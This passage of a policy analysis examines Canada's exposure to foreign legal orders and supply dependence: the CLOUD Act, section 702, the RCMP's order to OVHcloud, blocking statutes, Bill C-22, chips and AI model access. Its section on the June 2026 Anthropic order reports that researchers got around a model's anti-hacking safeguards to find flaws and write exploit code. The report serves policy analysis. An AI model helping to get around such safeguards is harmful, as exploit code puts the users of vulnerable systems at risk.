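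Congress also added a procedure for conflicts with foreign law. A provider has 14 days to object if it reasonably believes that the customer isn't American and doesn't live in the United States, and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign country. The court weighs the two governments' interests, the penalties the provider could face, the customer's and provider's ties to the United States, and whether investigators could get the evidence another way. The provider can usually withhold the data while the court decides, unless there is an emergency.

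A country qualifies only if it has a CLOUD Act agreement in force with the United States and its own laws offer providers similar rights. Canada has no such agreement, so a Canadian provider can't use this procedure to object that an order conflicts with Canadian law. It can still bring the kind of challenge Osler described, which is based on comity. Under this older principle, American judges consider other countries' interests before enforcing an order. Being able to bring this challenge doesn't settle how much weight judges give to a foreign law that forbids disclosure.

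The customer usually depends on the provider to make these arguments, because investigators with a warrant don't have to notify the customer. American law also protects providers from being sued for complying. Microsoft could afford to fight over the Dublin emails for more than four years, but a small Canadian provider might reasonably decide to hand over one customer's files.

### The agreement Canada and the United States have been negotiating

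Canada and the United States have been negotiating a CLOUD Act agreement since 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) presents such agreements as a way to help America's partners, who had complained that the existing legal assistance process was too cumbersome. With an agreement, Canadian police could send an order for a suspect's messages straight to Google instead of waiting months for American officials to handle the request. American police could also send orders directly to Canadian providers.

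An agreement would remove legal obstacles to answering a direct order from an American court, but it wouldn't by itself give the court jurisdiction over a company like Red River. The order would still need a basis in American law. An agreement could have some advantages for a company like Fundy, which might already be under an American court's jurisdiction. Fundy could use the special procedure to object to orders that conflicted with Canadian law. It could also tell a designated Canadian authority about an order for the communications of a Canadian citizen or resident, even if an American court had forbidden it to tell anyone else.

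Appleton wants Canada to suspend the talks. He argues that signing would count in international law as consent to American orders that reach into Canada, which would weaken later objections. He also points out that the two countries protect data differently. For example, the Supreme Court of Canada has recognised a privacy interest in IP addresses, while American investigators can get them from a provider with a subpoena. Canadians would lose some protection if an agreement let such requests go straight to companies.

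His evidence about the scale of these requests is less convincing. The Justice Department reported in 2024 that Britain had sent over 20,000 direct requests to American providers in two years, mostly to intercept communications as they happened. These were British requests to American companies, so they don't show how often American police would send orders to Canadian ones. American orders under the US–UK agreement also can't deliberately target people or companies located in Britain. If Canada obtained the same term, American police couldn't use the agreement to target a Toronto start-up, though they could still seek an ordinary warrant against a provider within US jurisdiction.

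Staying out of these agreements doesn't fully protect Canadians either. Appleton cites the lawyer Albert Gidari's warning that the agreements let one partner order a provider to intercept the communications of someone in a third country without that country's approval. Britain might use its agreement to have an American provider intercept a Canadian's messages, even though Canada hasn't signed one.

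Osler reported in October 2025 that there was still no agreement, and the talks were continuing when Appleton published his report in March 2026. There appears to have been no agreement by early December. American authorities can already send orders to providers within US jurisdiction, so suspending the talks would not protect the customers of Evergreen or Fundy.

### Intelligence collection under section 702

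Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications from providers. A special court reviews the programme's rules, usually once a year, but doesn't approve each target. The agencies don't need to suspect the target of a crime, so a Canadian official in Ottawa could be a target because of what she knows about trade policy.

In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that the government can compel. The range now includes most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which seems to cover many data centres. A provider can challenge a demand before the special court, but the customer will probably never learn of the demand.

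The American government still needs power over a company to enforce its demands, so Evergreen remains the most exposed of the four providers and Red River and Rhine the least. Fundy's position is even harder to judge under section 702 than under the CLOUD Act, because lawyers disagree about how far section 702 applies to a foreign company or data on foreign servers, and most of the proceedings are secret.

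Data can also be exposed on the way to the provider. Appleton notes that a significant share of internet traffic between Canadians passes through American networks. Scans that a Toronto hospital sends to Red River's servers in Winnipeg could pass through Chicago, where an American network operator might have to help intelligence agencies collect the traffic. Encrypting the connection would hide the scans from the operator, though it could still see which two computers were communicating.

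## Whether Canadian law could block foreign orders, and what the OVHcloud case shows

A provider under an American court's jurisdiction can still argue that Canadian law forbids it to comply. Some countries have made that argument possible by passing blocking statutes, which penalize companies for handing data to foreign authorities outside approved channels. Geist thinks Canadian privacy law could serve the same purpose. In the most relevant recent test, the French cloud company OVHcloud invoked France's blocking statute against the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) in Ottawa and lost.

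### The RCMP's order to OVHcloud

OVHcloud has its head office in Roubaix, France, and runs more than 46 data centres, two of them in Canada. On 19 April 2024, the Ontario Court of Justice issued a production order, which requires a person or company to give investigators documents or data. The RCMP wanted customer records linked to four IP addresses for a national security investigation. The machines at those addresses were in France, Britain and Australia. The police asked for subscriber details and metadata, but not the contents of anyone's files.

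The order named the French parent company and its Montreal subsidiary. According to court documents described in heise online's *Canadian Court*, the subsidiary had no technical access to the parent's data in Europe. The parent replied that it didn't operate in Canada and that French law prohibited it from answering.

That law dates from 1968. In a written answer published in the Assemblée nationale's *Décision d'un tribunal canadien concernant OVHcloud*, the French government explained that one article bans giving foreign authorities information that affects France's security, sovereignty or essential economic interests. Another requires foreign investigators to seek evidence through legal cooperation treaties. An individual who breaks the law risks six months in prison and an €18,000 fine, and a company risks a €90,000 fine.

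The French economy ministry wrote in May 2024 that handing the data directly to the RCMP would be illegal, and it repeated this in more detail in January 2025. The following month the French justice ministry promised to speed up the request if Canada used the treaty route. OVHcloud had already preserved the records. Both governments therefore wanted the RCMP to have the data and disagreed only about whether a French authority had to approve the transfer first.

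### Why the judge upheld the order

Judge Heather Perkins-McVey ruled against both companies on 25 September 2025 and gave them until 27 October to comply. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a blog post by a lawyer who helps companies respond to police demands, describes her reasons in detail and criticizes most of them.

She found that the Montreal subsidiary was connected closely enough to the records to count as possessing or controlling them. It could have the data preserved, and it had once helped police with an IP address in Germany. She also found that the court had jurisdiction over the French parent. She read earlier cases as allowing a foreign company to have a "virtual presence" in Canada without an office there. OVHcloud had data centres in the country and a website that presented the group as one worldwide business.

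Canadian law lets a judge cancel or change a production order if another law protects the information from disclosure. Perkins-McVey accepted that the French statute applied, but she gave it little weight because France rarely enforces it and she saw no real risk of prosecution. She held that the police could choose between the treaty and a production order. Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty* reports that she found the national security nature of the investigation outweighed the other concerns.

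The lawyer's best objection is that the Montreal subsidiary's help doesn't prove it controls the group's information. The subsidiary had passed on the German information because the group was willing and no law prevented it. If a court treats such help as proof of control, a careful subsidiary will stop helping, and the police will lose its cooperation even in ordinary cases where nobody objects.

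The earlier cases were also easier because the companies cooperated. In 2018 the British Columbia Court of Appeal allowed an order against Craigslist, the American classified advertising site, but Craigslist had already promised to comply if the police got one. Facebook had handed over the data before the Alberta Court of Appeal considered the matter in 2022. OVHcloud refused, so the Ontario judge had to decide whether a Canadian court could force a foreign company to break its own country's law.

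OVHcloud asked a higher court, the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, to review the decision and suspend the order during the review. It argued that it would otherwise have to choose which country's law to break before any court could hear the case properly. The company hasn't said publicly how that application ended, but the order evidently remained a threat. In a statement on 31 July, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply with a production order and with obstruction of justice, and said it would contest the charges "fully and vigorously".

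The dispute has gone beyond a threat of prosecution. The maximum fine for disobeying a production order is C$250,000, which is more than the French fine of €90,000, and obstruction is a more serious offence. A company that compared only the penalties would break French law. But the Canadian offence applies only to someone without a "lawful excuse", so OVHcloud can use the French statute again as a defence. A criminal court would then have to decide whether a foreign ban excuses disobedience, which is a different question from whether the order was reasonable.

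### Canada's own reach

Other foreign companies had received such orders before OVHcloud. Osler points out that Canadian courts have compelled foreign companies with a virtual presence in Canada to produce data from abroad, and that Britain and the European Union have comparable powers. McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police* describes an order for Snapchat data in California. According to McCarthy Tétrault, the trial judge in the Alberta case decided that a company's virtual presence let a court demand its data "wherever the data might be stored".

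The pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2018), in *Extra-Territorial Production Orders*, reported that Judge Wayne Gorman in Newfoundland had refused an order for data in the United States and expressly rejected the Craigslist ruling. Geist took the narrower view in March 2026, writing in *Scoping in the Tech Giants* (Geist, 2026) that a Canadian production order has no force outside the country, so Google has no legal obligation to obey one.

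That is hard to reconcile with the OVHcloud ruling, which Geist had cited three months earlier, but it does describe a practical limit. A Canadian court can punish a foreign company only if the company has something to lose in Canada, and OVHcloud has two data centres there.

American courts could apply the same reasoning to Canadian companies, which makes the case awkward for Ottawa. Fundy Cloud, the invented Halifax company with a subsidiary in Maine, could try to protect its Canadian customers by keeping the two businesses separate. If an American judge reasoned as Perkins-McVey did, Fundy might still lose because its website describes "our global infrastructure" and the Maine office once helped the local police. Canadian officials would then struggle to object that the judge had ignored the separation between the companies.

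The RCMP sought account records from OVHcloud, while American warrants can also cover the contents of files. The decision also comes from a provincial trial court, so other Canadian judges needn't follow it. But the RCMP asked for the order and Canadian authorities then laid charges, so Canada is now defending this power in practice, whatever the higher courts decide. This could complicate its turn towards Europe. According to Geist, the European conditions for sensitive cloud contracts would restrict Canadian police powers over providers, and the order to OVHcloud is an obvious example of what Europeans would want to restrict.

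### Geist's remedy

In his December 2025 column, Geist suggested that a modern privacy law with heavy penalties could serve as Canada's own blocking statute. He described the mechanism in only a few lines.

Applied to Fundy Cloud, it would go roughly like this:

1. Parliament forbids companies to give Canadians' personal information to a foreign authority unless the request comes through a treaty or a Canadian court, and sets heavy fines.
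2. An American court orders Fundy to hand over patient scans that it stores in Halifax.
3. Fundy asks the judge to cancel or narrow the order. It shows that obeying would break Canadian law and how large the fine would be.
4. The judge weighs the American interest in the evidence against Canada's interest in protecting it and the harm to Fundy.
5. The judge can enforce the order, limit it to less sensitive records, or tell the prosecutors to try the treaty with Canada first.
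6. If the judge enforces the order and Fundy still refuses, the judge decides how severely to punish it. The Canadian law can matter again at this point.

This approach has the advantage of applying to providers regardless of who owns them. The Canadian subsidiary of a Seattle company could face the same fine as Fundy, so the law could also protect customers of the American clouds that dominate the market. ISED's definition can't protect those customers because it only rewards them for leaving.

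The remedy depends on the fourth step, which is up to an American judge.

### How American judges weigh foreign bans

The leading American case concerned the same French blocking statute that OVHcloud relied on. In 1980 a light aircraft made by two French state-owned companies crashed in Iowa, and the people injured sued. The manufacturers refused to hand over documents held in France, arguing that the plaintiffs had to use an international treaty on gathering evidence and that the statute prohibited any other method.

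The US Supreme Court decided the case, known as *Aérospatiale*, in 1987. It ruled that the treaty was optional and, by five votes to four, declined to make courts try it first. A foreign blocking statute, the majority held, doesn't take away an American court's power to order a company within its jurisdiction to produce evidence, even if producing it breaks the foreign law. Judges should still consider the foreign country's interests, and the court listed five factors for them to weigh:

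- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- how much refusing would harm American interests, and how much complying would harm the foreign country's

Many lower courts also consider how much hardship the company would suffer and whether it has acted in good faith. Geist's fines would mainly affect the assessment of hardship, but they could also help show that Canada takes its own interest seriously.

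*Aérospatiale* was a civil case. Judges have applied similar factors to subpoenas in criminal investigations, but the American government usually has a stronger interest in a criminal investigation than in a dispute between two companies over money.

Foreign bans have usually failed. American courts have ordered production in the great majority of reported disputes over the French statute, and companies relying on Chinese secrecy laws have often lost too. But there are exceptions, including one for Canada:

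| Case | Foreign law | What the American court did |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, 1958 | Swiss secrecy laws | Upheld the order, but didn't let the trial court throw out the company's lawsuit for disobeying it |
| Federal appeals court, 1977 | Canadian rules on uranium records | Cancelled a contempt ruling against a uranium company |
| Federal trial court in Illinois, 1979 | The same Canadian rules | Ordered uranium companies to produce the records |
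| Federal appeals court, 1983 | Greek bank secrecy | Set aside an order for records in Athens |
| Federal appeals court, 1987 | A foreign country's bank secrecy | Cancelled a contempt ruling against a bank |
| Federal appeals court, 1992 | Chinese state secrecy | Upheld daily fines against a Chinese company |
| Texas Supreme Court, 1995 | German data protection | Protected Volkswagen's internal phone book |
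| Federal appeals court, 2019 | Chinese banking rules | Upheld fines against three banks |

The two uranium cases show how much a company's role in a lawsuit can matter. Canada had banned the release of records about an international uranium cartel. In the 1977 case, the company resisting the order, Rio Algom, was only a witness and had tried in good faith to get Canada's permission. In the 1979 case, the uranium producers were defendants accused of fixing prices, and the judge would not let a foreign government's ban shield them from American antitrust law.

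Like Rio Algom, a cloud provider normally has records about a suspect but isn't a suspect itself. The bank in the 1987 case wasn't a suspect either, and the appeals court objected to forcing it to break another country's law on that country's soil. Fundy could make the same argument if its engineers in Halifax would have to copy the scans. The argument is weaker for the Canadian subsidiary of a Seattle company if staff in Seattle can retrieve the files, since nobody in Canada would have to do anything.

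The risk of punishment also has to be believable. In the Greek case, bank employees in Athens could have gone to prison for answering an American tax inquiry. France's blocking statute, by contrast, has led to only one known conviction, of a lawyer fined €10,000 in a case that ended in 2007. Foreign judges noticed how rarely the law was enforced. Since 2022, France has tried to make it more credible by having the economy ministry issue formal opinions on whether it applies, which companies can show to foreign authorities. OVHcloud's two letters from the ministry persuaded Perkins-McVey that the law applied but not that anyone would enforce it.

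Judges also tend to give more weight to a foreign law that serves a domestic purpose. France extended its statute in 1980 largely to obstruct American lawsuits, so American judges have tended to see it as a tactic. Germany's data protection law governed how Volkswagen handled its employees' details regardless of any American lawsuit. The Texas court also noted that the plaintiffs could get much of what they needed elsewhere.

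This is the best argument for Geist's choice of privacy law over a pure blocking statute. A general privacy law that Canada enforced against its own companies would look like a real national policy, though it would still offer no guarantee. The European Union's data protection law has a rule against foreign orders that don't rest on an international agreement, and fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. American judges in civil cases have still often ordered parties to produce documents, sometimes with names removed or strict limits on who may see them.

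A provider also has a stronger case against a foreign order when a working treaty process could supply the data. In the 2019 case, the American courts doubted that China would supply the bank records if asked through official channels. In OVHcloud's case, by contrast, France had offered to process Canada's request within weeks, OVHcloud had preserved the data, and the request covered only four IP addresses. OVHcloud had a good case on most of the *Aérospatiale* factors, but it still lost before a Canadian judge. A Canadian provider in a criminal case in the United States would probably win a narrower order at best.

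### The blocking laws Canada already has

Ontario passed a law of this kind in 1947, after American antitrust investigators demanded records from Canadian paper companies, and Quebec followed in 1958. Quebec's Business Concerns Records Act prohibits people from removing business documents from the province because a foreign court or official demands them. But it lets a Quebec company send records to its head office or an affiliate elsewhere in the ordinary course of business, which for a cloud company may include routinely copying files between offices. An American court overrode the act in a 1988 asbestos case. In 1993 the Supreme Court of Canada held that Quebec couldn't use it to block lawsuits in other provinces.

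The federal Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act, passed in 1985 after the uranium dispute, is more promising. It lets the attorney general forbid a company from giving records to a foreign court that is infringing Canadian sovereignty or harming significant Canadian trade interests. Companies that disobey can be fined up to C$1.5 million, and individuals can be imprisoned for up to five years. Canada has used the act mainly to stop companies from obeying the American embargo on Cuba.

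An order under this act would give an American judge clear evidence of Canada's interest, because the attorney general would have looked at the particular case and objected. It would also cover any business records, such as a start-up's model or source code, which a privacy law might not protect. But the attorney general has to know about the American demand first, and may never find out if the court has forbidden the provider to tell anyone. A fine of C$1.5 million would also be a small expense for a company as large as Bell.

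Federal privacy law is an even weaker barrier to foreign orders. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) covers most private companies, and it allows them to disclose personal information without consent to comply with a warrant or order from a body with jurisdiction to compel it. The act doesn't say that the body must be Canadian. A provider in an American court would therefore struggle to show that PIPEDA forbids it to comply, and without a conflict between the two laws, the judge would have no reason to weigh Canadian law against the order.

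PIPEDA has few penalties in any case. The maximum fine is C$100,000, for a short list of offences such as hiding a data breach. The privacy commissioner can't order a company to change its practices. In August 2025, he found that Google had broken the law by continuing to show certain articles in searches for a person's name. A year later, he asked a judge to make Google comply, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026).

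Bill C-27 would have introduced fines of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of worldwide revenue, but it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. PIPEDA was still in force when the commissioner went to court against Google in August 2026. Quebec has stricter rules, with maximum fines of C$25 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, and companies there must assess the privacy risks before they send personal information out of the province.

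Higher fines alone wouldn't have produced the conflict Geist wants. Bill C-27 kept an exception for court orders much like the one in PIPEDA, so a provider that obeyed an American warrant could have argued that it owed no fine. For Geist's remedy to work, a Canadian privacy law would have to limit that exception to Canadian orders and requests under treaties, a detail his column doesn't go into.

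The fines would also, in some cases, punish companies for conflicts they did nothing to start. OVHcloud had annual revenue of about €1 billion, so a fine of 4 percent would be roughly €40 million, more than 400 times the penalty it risks under the blocking statute. A fine that size might have changed the judge's mind. If it hadn't, the company would have been heavily fined for obeying a court in a dispute between two governments. A small Canadian provider might not survive a fine of the same percentage. Parliament could reduce the danger by excusing companies that had objected in good faith and lost, but this would make the conflict look less serious to a foreign judge.

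### What Bill C-22 would change

While privacy reform has stalled, Parliament has nearly finished passing a law that would give investigators more access to data. The Senate passed Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, on 3 December 2026 by 58 votes to 6, according to *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026). The bill now returns to the House of Commons, which must consider the Senate's amendments.

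The government argues that Canadian investigators lack necessary tools that police elsewhere have. Investigations into terrorism, organised crime and the sexual exploitation of children often depend on data from foreign platforms, and requesting it under a treaty can take months. Police have wanted a law like this for more than two decades. Senator Pierre Dalphond asked why Canada should demand less of companies such as Google, Apple and Microsoft than the United States does. Geist answered that the American law the senator had in mind covers telephone carriers and excludes messaging services.

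Part of the bill responds directly to the problem in the OVHcloud case. A judge could authorise police to ask a foreign company for subscriber information or for transmission data, which shows how and when people communicated. Geist stresses that the company could refuse. The judge's approval would mainly help make the answer usable as evidence in Canada. Such a request would be less of an affront to France than a production order, though a French company that answered it could still be breaking the blocking statute.

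Justice officials have said they want to ratify the Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which would let police in one member country send an order for subscriber information directly to a provider in another. This would give police an approved way to get at least names and account details in future cases like OVHcloud's. If Canada and the United States both joined, American police could also send requests directly to Canadian providers without a Canadian court reviewing them first. Countries can opt out of the provision on direct orders, and Canada's privacy commissioner recommended doing so.

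The bill would also prepare Canada to act on foreign orders. The Parliament of Canada's *Lawful Access Act, 2026* (2026) would change the statute that governs legal assistance to other countries. The summary in Parliament's *Loi concernant l’accès légal* refers to foreign decisions that compel someone in Canada to produce transmission data or subscriber information. Canadian authorities could then help enforce such a decision through an official process.

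That could help a Canadian provider resist an American order. One of the *Aérospatiale* factors is whether investigators have another way to get the information, and Fundy could tell the judge that Canada now offers a quick one. The argument would help only with account records and metadata, because the new process doesn't cover the contents of files. An American prosecutor who wanted the hospital scans would still have to choose between the older, slower treaty process and a direct order.

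Other parts of the bill increase the data that any court could demand. The government could require some providers to keep metadata for up to six months. *The Bill C-22 Surveillance Map* (Geist, 2026) reports that officials want providers to retain information they don't always collect or keep today, including signals between phones and cell towers, because police could later use it to work out where a phone had been. Senator Colin Deacon proposed limiting the rule to metadata that providers already collect. An official objected that this "would undermine one of the key goals of the legislation", and the full Senate rejected the proposal 38 to 32, according to *The Bill C-22 Metadata Debate* (Geist, 2026). The rule is meant for Canadian investigations, but once a telecommunications company with American business has six months of location records, an American court can order it to produce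 them too.

*Three Fixes for Lawful Access* (Geist, 2026) summarises what Geist asked for when he testified to the Senate's national security committee on 16 November: drop mandatory metadata retention or limit it to 30 days, state plainly that the government can't make a provider weaken encryption, and narrow a new power to demand subscriber information. That power has the lowest threshold in Canadian criminal law, and officials confirmed it could apply to a daycare. None of these fixes deals with foreign court orders, but the first two would leave less readable data for a foreign court to seek.

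The committee accepted 11 amendments. In *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026), Geist welcomed one that would require the government to be satisfied that each obligation it imposes is "necessary and proportionate". The government opposes that amendment. On the last day of debate, the Senate voted 49 to 13 against a proposal to protect encryption from the bill's decryption rule.

These votes could eventually matter in an American court. If a Canadian provider asked a judge to respect Canada's strong interest in privacy, the prosecutor would probably cite Bill C-22 and the charges against OVHcloud.

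## Dependence on foreign chips, software and AI models

A foreign court order concerns data that a Canadian provider already holds, but a foreign government or supplier could also do harm by refusing to sell the provider what it needs. Geist mentions foreign chips, software and models only in a parenthesis, when he rates the Access Fund strongest on technology and operations, though they make up most of what a Canadian-owned data centre runs on. ISED's four conditions apply to the provider but not to its suppliers.

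According to RBC, one of Canada's biggest banks, three American companies receive about 85 percent of the country's spending on cloud infrastructure. Three others account for about 88 percent of businesses' use of large AI models, and Nvidia has 80 to 90 percent of the market for advanced AI chips. The fund's higher rate could reduce the American share of cloud spending. It doesn't address dependence on foreign AI models, and a Canadian cloud company that grows with its help will probably buy more from Nvidia.

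### Chips

Nvidia designs its chips in California. A single company in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that come almost entirely from ASML in the Netherlands. Jaxson Khan, who helped design Canada's compute strategy, described these choke points in Research Money's *Fully sovereign AI is not possible for Canada*. The article also reports doubts that Canada could significantly affect the supply chain within five to ten years.

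The US government could cut off Canada's supply of new chips by requiring export licences and refusing to grant them. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip sales to most of the world, but it exempted Canada and 17 other allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. A war over Taiwan would be worse for Canada, because an exemption would not help if Taiwan's chip factories stopped production.

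If Canada were cut off from new foreign chips, those already in its data centres would keep working, and Nvidia says it builds no kill switch into its chips. Within months, an expanding provider would be unable to fill new orders, but one that wasn't expanding might manage for years. If 5 percent of its chips failed each year without replacement, a provider with 1,000 chips would still have about 857 after three years, though competitors abroad would by then have faster ones.

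AMD and Google also design AI chips. Buying from them gives a Canadian provider some protection against Nvidia's prices and shortages, but none against the US government, because both companies are American. The Chinese company Huawei sells AI chips too, but Canada announced in 2022 that it would ban Huawei equipment from 5G networks, so Huawei is an unlikely supplier for a sovereignty programme.

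Smaller alternatives to Nvidia can disappear. MacMillan recalls in *Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* that Bell launched a "sovereign" AI network in May 2025 with the American chip company Groq as its only supplier for running models. Seven months later, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder. Bell still owned its data centres, but Groq was no longer much of a rival to Nvidia.

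### CUDA and cloud management software

Programmers use Nvidia's CUDA software to run calculations on its chips. CUDA is free, but Nvidia owns it and designs it for its own hardware. If Nvidia stopped supplying CUDA to Canada, existing copies would keep working, but over the following months new models and tools would begin to require newer versions that Canadian users couldn't get.

How easily a start-up can switch from Nvidia's chips depends on how it wrote its code. Many teams use PyTorch, a free toolkit that also runs on AMD's chips, and could move with modest changes. A team that wrote its own CUDA code to save computing time or memory would have to rewrite and retest it. The subsidy doesn't distinguish between these teams, although those using PyTorch could change suppliers much faster.

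A cloud provider also needs software to divide its machines among customers, control who logs in and measure what each customer uses. Many companies have used VMware for part of this. Broadcom, an American company, bought VMware in 2023 and then stopped selling permanent licences, and some customers complained of steep price rises. A foreign supplier's business decisions can therefore disrupt a Canadian cloud even when no government is involved.

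Losing such software could cause problems at the next licence renewal, and losing security updates could cause them within weeks, because hackers look for systems that haven't fixed newly discovered flaws. But software like this has much better substitutes than chips do. OpenStack, which OVHcloud uses, is open source, so anyone can copy, run and modify it. Moving a working cloud onto it takes months and skilled staff, but no foreign company can revoke the right to use it.

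Dependence on foreign software also affects operational sovereignty. A provider with a Canadian board can decide which software to buy, but if it has built everything around one foreign product, it may have little choice when the contract ends. ISED would learn more about this risk by asking providers how long it would take them to replace their main software than by checking the nationality of their directors.

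### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Access to an AI model can end much faster. On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on computer security.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control order from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order "unprecedented" and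 reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. They had used Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, said that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could do the same. It disputed the reason for the order but obeyed it.

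| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released for general use | Released to selected security partners |
| 12 June | Suspended for everyone | Suspended for everyone |
| 26 June | Still suspended | US government approves access for some American organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Restored, but still not for general use |

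Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the 26 June approval covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. To settle the dispute, Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised to give the government early access to powerful new models for testing. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

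The public was without Fable for 19 days. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could fall back on a slightly older one. Fable had also been out for only three days, too short for many businesses to have built products around it. A similar order against a model that companies had used for a year, or against several American developers at once, would do far more damage.

Canadian ownership of computing made no difference to who lost access to Fable. A start-up that rented all its chips from Red River Cloud, the invented Winnipeg company with no American business, would have lost Fable at the same moment as an Amazon customer, because Anthropic sells the model through its own service and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and doesn't let customers download it. Anthropic also required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable, so a health start-up could keep its scans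 in Winnipeg and still leave patient details with an American company by including them in questions to the model.

### Geist's argument about being locked out

Geist (2026) argued in *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat Canada Missed*, a July column for *The Globe and Mail*, that Canadians had worried so much about foreigners getting into their data that they overlooked the risk of losing access to the best models. The US government could now decide who used them and on what terms. Canada had no guarantee of access, though it needed such models to defend its computer systems and keep its companies competitive.

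The partial release of Mythos is Geist's best evidence. Canada's cyber defence agency had access to Anthropic's most advanced model through the partner programme before the shutdown, but the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore access for its international partners. Even a few days' delay could matter to an agency trying to fix a flaw before attackers find it.

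Geist looks for a remedy in trade negotiations rather than in a computing rule. He wants Canada to use its talks with the United States to obtain a legal assurance that Canadian firms will face the same security requirements as American ones, with no exclusion based on nationality. If that fails, he wants Canada to get priority over other allies. He points out that the two countries already share intelligence and defend the continent together.

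Canada could have used a trade clause on 26 June to ask why its own agency wasn't on the list. The clause would be less useful against an order like the one of 12 June, because the existing North American trade agreement lets each country take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. The US government would probably insist on the same exception in a new agreement. A promise about the queue might be easier to get, but a president could ignore it when Canada needed it.

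Rules about who owns a data centre cannot give Canada a copy of Anthropic's model. However, companies can use Canadian data centres to run open-weight models, whose developers have published the numbers that make them work. Once a company has downloaded such a model, neither the developer nor the US government can switch it off. ISED could encourage companies to use these models by asking applicants to show that their product still works with a second model, preferably one they can run themselves.

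Geist doubts that open models are enough for many organisations. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Brookings Institution and a Brussels think tank, cites analysts who found that open models were on average about 15 months behind the best closed ones. The gap has probably narrowed since, and a start-up that sorts medical forms may not notice it. It matters much more in cybersecurity, where an attacker may have a better model than the defender.

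Geist also calls reliance on Chinese AI a "non-starter", which is too sweeping if it includes open models. An open Chinese model running in Winnipeg needn't send data to China, and nobody in Beijing can withdraw it. A user would still have to test it for political bias and hidden flaws, and a hospital might reasonably decide not to take the risk.

### Building more in Canada

Khan and Sean Mullin, two architects of Canada's compute strategy, wrote a March report for the University of Toronto's Munk School. According to Hemmadi (2026), they urged Canada to avoid relying on foreign-controlled models, either by supporting Cohere or by pooling computing power with other middle powers to develop open-source systems.

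Government support for Cohere is a more direct response than the Access Fund to the danger Geist describes, because the US government can't order a Toronto company to stop serving Canadians as easily as it ordered Anthropic. But Cohere depends on Nvidia's chips, and the Canadian government's earlier funding went towards computing from CoreWeave, an American company. RBC nevertheless lists Cohere's CoreWeave project as part of Canada's "domestic stack". Cohere also has far less money than the leading American developers, so it is more plausible as a supplier for ordinary business tasks than as a replacement for Mythos.

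The November budget pledged 500 megawatts of computing capacity. The government plans to use "backstops and offtake agreements", according to *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026), an article on the technology news site BetaKit. Under an offtake agreement, a buyer commits in advance to buy some of the computing capacity. A backstop is a guarantee that covers the developer if the buyer can't pay. Data centre developers need customers to commit to large purchases before lenders will finance construction, and they prefer established foreign companies with good credit to Canadian start-ups that might fail. Ottawa could gather start-ups into a group large enough to interest a developer and guarantee their purchases.

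Canada has about 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity, so another 500 would be a large increase. Mullin told BetaKit that the extra 500 might be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029, though he thought the target reasonable. The government hasn't settled the details or said that the new capacity must meet ISED's definition.

The pledge would increase Canada's dependence on foreign chips, at least at first. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, used 2 kilowatts, 500 megawatts would power 250,000 chips. At an assumed price of US$40,000 each, they would cost US$10 billion, and most of that would probably go to Nvidia. Because Canada would have the machines, it would be better protected against a sudden loss of foreign cloud services, but it would be more exposed to a long interruption in chip supplies.

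Nvidia has good reason to welcome such plans. It promotes national "AI factories" filled with its chips, and its sales don't depend on whether Canadians or Americans own the buildings. Yew, Creasey and colleagues warn in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) that companies selling "sovereign" AI products may come to define sovereignty on their own terms.

### Managed interdependence

Tanner and colleagues think almost no country can control everything AI needs, from minerals to models. They recommend "managed interdependence", which means finding out where a country depends on others, using a wider range of suppliers and partners, and making it easier to switch between them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC all donate to Brookings, and the conclusion suits their interests. The report says donors had no influence, and its evidence about chip supply would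 be hard to dispute regardless of who funded it.

For each kind of dependence, Tanner and colleagues want governments to ask how much harm a disruption would do and whether other suppliers exist. They also want governments to ask whether they could improve the situation within about three to five years and, if not, how they could limit the risk. Canada can't build an advanced chip industry in that time, but it can help several Canadian cloud providers grow. This reasoning defends ISED's definition better than the claim that it delivers technological sovereignty, because the money goes where Canada has a realistic chance of reducing its dependence.

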